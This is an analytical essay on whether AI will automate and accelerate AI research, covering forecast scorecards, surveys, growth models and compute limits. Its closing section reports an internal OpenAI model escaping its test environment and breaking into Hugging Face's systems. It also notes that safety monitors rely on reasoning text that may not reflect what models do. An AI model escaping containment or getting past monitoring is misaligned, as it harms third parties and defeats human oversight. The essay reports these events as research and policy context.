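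The measure closest to the scenario's main idea, how much AI speeds up AI research, fell furthest short of its forecast. Second Thoughts, a website that criticised the scorecard, pointed out that this speed-up was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that the leading labs' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure. Revenue is fair evidence of how useful AI has become to customers, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

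Lifland and Kokotajlo explained the low figure by saying that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's starting value. Their error was partly in judging how much AI was helping at the time, which nobody could measure well.

Later scorecards have been more favourable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same project, put the pace at 70 to 90% in August. It left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may account for part of the improvement. Johannes Haus, a consultant, split the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and estimated progress at about 70% until late in 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* found the scenario largely right about revenue, power use, data centre spending,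 coding and hacking, but much less accurate about how these changes would affect society.

The forecasters had reported similar misses in August. AI was a less prominent public concern than they had predicted, at least on the survey they had chosen, and they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort.

### How the authors changed their dates

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted him as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*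 moved his date to mid-2028.

The biggest change came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term describes the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. A version of the project's model that used Eli Lifland's median assumptions from 2025 gave March 2032, so his date moved more than four years earlier in about a year.

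Revisions this large suggest that the earlier forecasts were too confident, even though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate implies AI is making progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They also calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the speed-up had been the scenario's weakest measure nine months earlier.

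How surprising the result is depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 instead of 2. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06, and AI would have sped up progress by 1.3/1.06, or about 1.23 times. That speedup would be much less surprising under the project's model.

Agreement between methods can also give false confidence. In August Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue, gave almost the same date. But he had chosen the assumptions for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

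Other observers changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they updated too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but argues that faster AI research at one company does not show that AI will soon beat experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

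### Benchmarks and real effects

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest project asked people to predict where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, many of them fairly junior people working in AI who expected rapid progress. The last column below shows the actual rise as a share of the rise they predicted, so 100% is a perfect forecast.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise / predicted rise |
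|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
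| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were good overall, and nearly exact for RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI R&D. The two forecasts for effects outside the laboratory were much less accurate, and they erred in opposite directions. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. But even if the forecasters had started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

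Benchmark trends are easier to extend because there are many past scores and the rules stay the same. Nobody had comparable data on public concern. Even a correct benchmark forecast may be weak evidence of how well AI can do research. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research with millions of lines of code, so a high score does not mean AI can automate the work.

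Forecasters did much better at predicting how capable models would become than at predicting what would follow. They did not always overestimate AI's practical effects, as the revenue figures show. In the survey, they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and it did.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

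In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small study in which they asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) whether AI progress would become three times as fast.

The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice the compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability, effective compute has quadrupled. A threefold acceleration would mean that effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

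The specialists gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI could beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Results above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts very little, since many already expected such results.

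It is too early to score this forecast because the last two-year period that counts is 2027 through 2028. Progress would have to average three times the old pace over those years. METR's November estimate was about twice the earlier pace, but it covered only one company and used a different measure. That estimate makes 8% look low, though it is still well short of the required tripling.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a catastrophe on the scale of COVID and a halving of world energy use in a year, the specialists gave a median chance of over 18% and the superforecasters less than 0.5%. The gap did not close even when they imagined a threefold or tenfold acceleration. There were so few participants that a few different answers could have shifted the medians, but general forecasting skill and knowledge of AI clearly led people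 to very different conclusions.

### What 25 researchers expected

Interviews show the reasoning behind such differences better than probabilities do. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, only 14% of the 182 they had invited. They found seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

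Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) adds that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

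The participants also suggested milestones that would change their minds. Several now have at least a provisional answer.

| Milestone | Suggested by | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and coding competitions | Company researcher | Passed |
| 10,000 lines of correct code | Professor | Probably passed; a reader of jessicata's list thought Claude Opus 4.5 could do something similar |
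| Working without a readable chain of thought | Company researcher | Partly passed; OpenAI's chief scientist says models can do this on some complex tasks |
| A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity | Non-profit researcher | Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times in informal polls, but nobody has confirmed it |
| A 40-hour time horizon | Company researcher | Not yet; METR's highest figure is 27 hours |
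| A new kind of post-training that works on a large model | PhD student | Not shown; agents failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a method |

Field lists the competition results as a milestone passed since the interviews, but one participant had already cited them as evidence in their interview. Field also lists progress towards autonomous research, such as Sakana's AI Scientist and Karpathy's autoresearch. Both run complete research loops, but neither is close to running a leading lab's research.

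The researcher who suggested the 40-hour milestone assumed that time horizons would double every four months and that reaching 40 hours might take five more doublings, or 20 months, which would put the milestone in spring 2027. If METR's current trend continues, the horizon will reach 40 hours around January, slightly ahead of that schedule.

The interviews cannot show what AI researchers as a whole believe, because the sample was not random and people who had thought a lot about automated research were more likely to be included. One researcher developed all the answer categories, and Claude sorted some of the answers, so another team might have counted a few views differently.

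### Do people inside the labs forecast better?

The people Field interviewed offered three explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company researchers see new models months before the public and have seen past objections proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and those companies need to impress investors. Academics face pressures too. One participant said that criticism shows competence in academia, and another said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

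Of 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked, nine were wrong, eight of them because they expected too much. The only clearly correct one came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and found only one correct, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bold predictions are overrepresented in both lists, though, because people notice them more.

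In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

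Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits that rule if the forecast applied only to Anthropic. By the same rule, OpenAI's 29-month target for an automated researcher would take one to three times as long, which means OpenAI would reach it between March 2028 and early 2033. That is a rough guide at best, since Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, and a delay in writing code may have little in common with a delay in learning to choose good research questions.

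Working inside a lab seems to help most in forecasting trends that labs can already measure. The company researcher's estimate for time horizons has held up well so far. On research ideas, the academics' doubts have held up better. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that the language models of the time could not produce truly groundbreaking ideas, and agents have since failed external tests of invention and judgement. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

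## Would automated research speed itself up?

Forecasts of superintelligence by 2027 or 2030 assume both that AI will take over research and that automated researchers will find improvements faster than further improvements become harder to find. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee the second. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that chip design already has such a loop, since better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. The outcome depends on the strength of the loop, for which economists have a standard model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general.

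### The standard model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. In the model,

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If 16 times the labour makes research eight times faster, λ is 0.75. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless the lab adds labour.

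While people do the research, a lab has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace. Now suppose that AI does all of it. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. With a new constant *k*, the growth rate becomes

*k* × *A*^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5, there are two cases:

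- If λ is 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93%, of the time of the last.
- If λ is 0.4, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^0.1, or about 107%, of the time of the last.

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take about 7.5 years in the first case, 14 years in the second, and ten years at a constant pace. The difference becomes extreme only later. In the model, the accelerating case reaches infinitely many doublings within about 15 years, so something the model leaves out must intervene before then.

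The ratio also doesn't measure how fast progress is at the start. Suppose automation suddenly gives a lab 100 times as much research labour. Even with λ at 0.4, research goes 100^0.4, or about 6.3, times faster, so the first doubling takes two months instead of a year. Each later doubling takes longer than the last, but *A* would have to grow 100 million times before the pace fell back to where it began. A dramatic burst of progress is therefore possible even if the ratio is below 1, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't show whether the ratio is above 1.

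### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from the period when people did the work. If efficiency and labour both grow steadily, the benefit of extra labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *L*

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold and the staff of leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07.

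Earlier estimates vary more. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's comparison also includes estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central ratio | Range |
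|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Growth of efficiency and of research inputs | None given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

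Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The method also attributes to researchers gains that may have come from the labs' growing stock of chips, and it assumes that λ and β will be the same for AI systems doing research as they were for people.

### When AI can do only some of the work

The standard model treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computing students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. In his own model, automated research speeds itself up only if AI becomes more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and, at the same time, becomes able to do more of them. Efficiency alone isn't enough because the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and new abilities alone aren't enough because the lab spreads the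 same compute over more tasks.

He estimates the growth in abilities from METR's time horizons. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were doing 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them 4%, and the next 1.6%. The ratio for abilities is then 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

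Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The uncertainty comes largely from the rate of efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The leading labs could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their own models are becoming more efficient.

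The estimate for abilities may be too generous, because it measures a task's difficulty only by how long a person needs to do it. Agents failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a method even though they had plenty of time and compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of which tasks AI can do by examining the whole loop, from more efficient software to better models to faster research. It estimates from past data that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain acceleration without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must roughly double the lab's effective research effort, a gain of about 15% per point.

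The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. If Anthropic's researchers later became four times as productive, as they reported in the spring, the gain per point was 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. Anthropic's staff have since reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up, but with models that also score higher, so the gain per point has not necessarily risen. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise, because recent generations of models have helped researchers far more than the early ones did.

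This is the best available evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in mid-2026. But the calculation is rough, and an error of a few percentage points per point would reverse the conclusion.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and how much limited compute would slow automated research may be the most important disagreement about an intelligence explosion. If every useful experiment needs 100 chips for a week, a lab with 10,000 chips can run 100 experiments a week, whether it has 100 researchers or a million. This limit matters much less if the extra researchers can get the same information from smaller or better-chosen experiments.

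Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as research advances.

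An elasticity of exactly 1 lies between these cases, but it makes acceleration harder. If labour accounts for 55% of research effort, as in Greenblatt's rough formula, then 0.55 × λ has to exceed β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the product is only 0.33, so each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last instead of 7% less.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result depended on how they counted compute. When they used raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. When they used the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that labour could hardly replace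 compute at all.

The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so an experiment on a leading model cost more each year even though a unit of compute cost less. The right measure depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption, which fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, about nine times as much as the final runs used.

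Hans Gundlach and colleagues found some direct evidence that scale matters. In their study, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, better algorithms improved training efficiency by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for leading ones. If many improvements pay off only at large scale, a lab whose compute stopped growing would soon run out of them. But labs may have found these improvements because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for ideas that work at their current scale.

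Eth and Davidson think labs can work around both the expense of experiments and the months it takes to train a model. Agents' success at small-scale tuning gives this view some support, but nobody has shown that such tuning is enough. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could test the view by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

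### Limits on speed

Even a strong feedback loop takes time to complete each cycle. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and argues that most models wrongly ignore it. He illustrates it with a scenario by Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

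If each round takes at least three months, because training and testing each new system takes time, the doublings reach that limit after 3.75 years and then continue at four a year. That is still a 16-fold gain every year, but progress never becomes infinite. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last. Ord's argument therefore rules out the most extreme outcome, but it is not very reassuring about the next few years.

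Each added researcher may also help less than the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Copies of one model may also think too much alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

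The standard model's λ may fall as the number of AI researchers becomes very large. Improvements in coordinating agents could prevent this, but only if they come fast enough. Trammell concludes that a historical ratio below 1 would still count against a software explosion, but a ratio above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to see when the extra agents start duplicating work. That would be much easier than measuring λ inside a company.

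### Feedback between labs and industries

A single lab may also be the wrong place to look for the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. His number is

gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system / increase in difficulty

Suppose a small advance makes later research 30% more productive, half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 10% harder. The surviving gain divided by the added difficulty is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5, so the effect of the advance grows from one cycle to the next. If only a quarter of the gain survives, the ratio is 0.75 and the effect shrinks. The equal-compute test for recursion measures something similar for one system but leaves out the increase in difficulty.

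Labs also learn from each other. In Burtsev's example, two labs each have a number of 0.7 by themselves, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through papers, software and staff who change jobs. Together they have a number of 1.1, so progress can amplify itself across the field even though it couldn't within either lab alone. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these transfers, but the example suggests that evidence from one company, such as Anthropic, could miss part of the effect.

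*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. Better software can help people design better chips, which run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Because these loops reinforce each other, the combined system could accelerate even if the ratio for software research alone were below 1. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

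However, the loops through industry are much slower than the software loop because companies have to build factories and power stations. The six-year result also comes from a simple simulation, and Ord's argument about generation time applies to it especially strongly. A more believable conclusion from the simulation is that a forecast that assumes a fixed supply of chips could be too pessimistic.

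The pace of AI progress depends heavily on growth in compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware delivers 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve 11-fold a year instead of threefold to maintain the present pace.

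### The sceptics' case

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, wrote one of the best-known arguments against runaway improvement, the 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a whole civilisation's accumulated knowledge, so improving a brain in isolation achieves little. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better tools for making more discoveries. Yet he argued that science still advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponential growth in the number of scientists, because each advance makes the next one harder.

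The standard model includes that last point as β. Steady progress with ever more scientists shows that β is above zero, but not whether λ is larger than β. Science also lacked the link that matters most here, because a discovery in physics does not immediately double the number of physicists. Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer, because an AI researcher can learn only as fast as its experiments produce results. This is another form of the dispute over compute.

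Other sceptics doubt that AI will supply the right kind of labour. The researchers Field interviewed most often doubted it because general intelligence might need a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or taste. It is hard to train AI to make such breakthroughs, because there is little data on them and even experts can't reliably recognise them in advance. If that is right, adding automated researchers would mostly produce more of the improvements they already make, and *L* would not grow with *A* as the model assumes.

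Those who expect research to speed itself up can reply that most progress has come from many small improvements, and that a process can speed up a great deal before it levels off. Ord notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve may cover many orders of magnitude. Both sides can therefore accept that limits exist and still disagree sharply about the next ten years.

### Slowing down on purpose

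Developers could also choose to slow the loop. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold".

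The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations during the pause to test its safeguards. A pause on large runs may therefore do little to slow automated research. If a new generation of models takes four months, a two-week delay lengthens one cycle by about an eighth. A lab could even use the spare chips for the small experiments in which agents do best, unless it limits those too.

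The new monitoring may have a more lasting effect. The work it covers needs about 20% more compute. If it covered all research and compute had the 45% weight used above, research would slow by about 8%. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and they must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitors partly depend on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing.

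Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. The usual difficulty with a pause by one company is that its competitors can carry on.

According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement warning that their firms may be close to automating AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

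The statement asks for the ability to slow down together but does not commit any company to doing so. Some signatories would benefit commercially from appearing close to a breakthrough, but they are also asking for limits on their own work that could hurt their businesses. The statement is therefore stronger evidence that they take fast automation seriously than that they are right about the timing.

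An agreement would also need a way to check that everyone was keeping to it. Field says this is possible in principle but that the technical systems for it do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Secrecy would make checking harder. Half of the 20 researchers who gave him a clear view expected companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders might not know how much research the models were doing.
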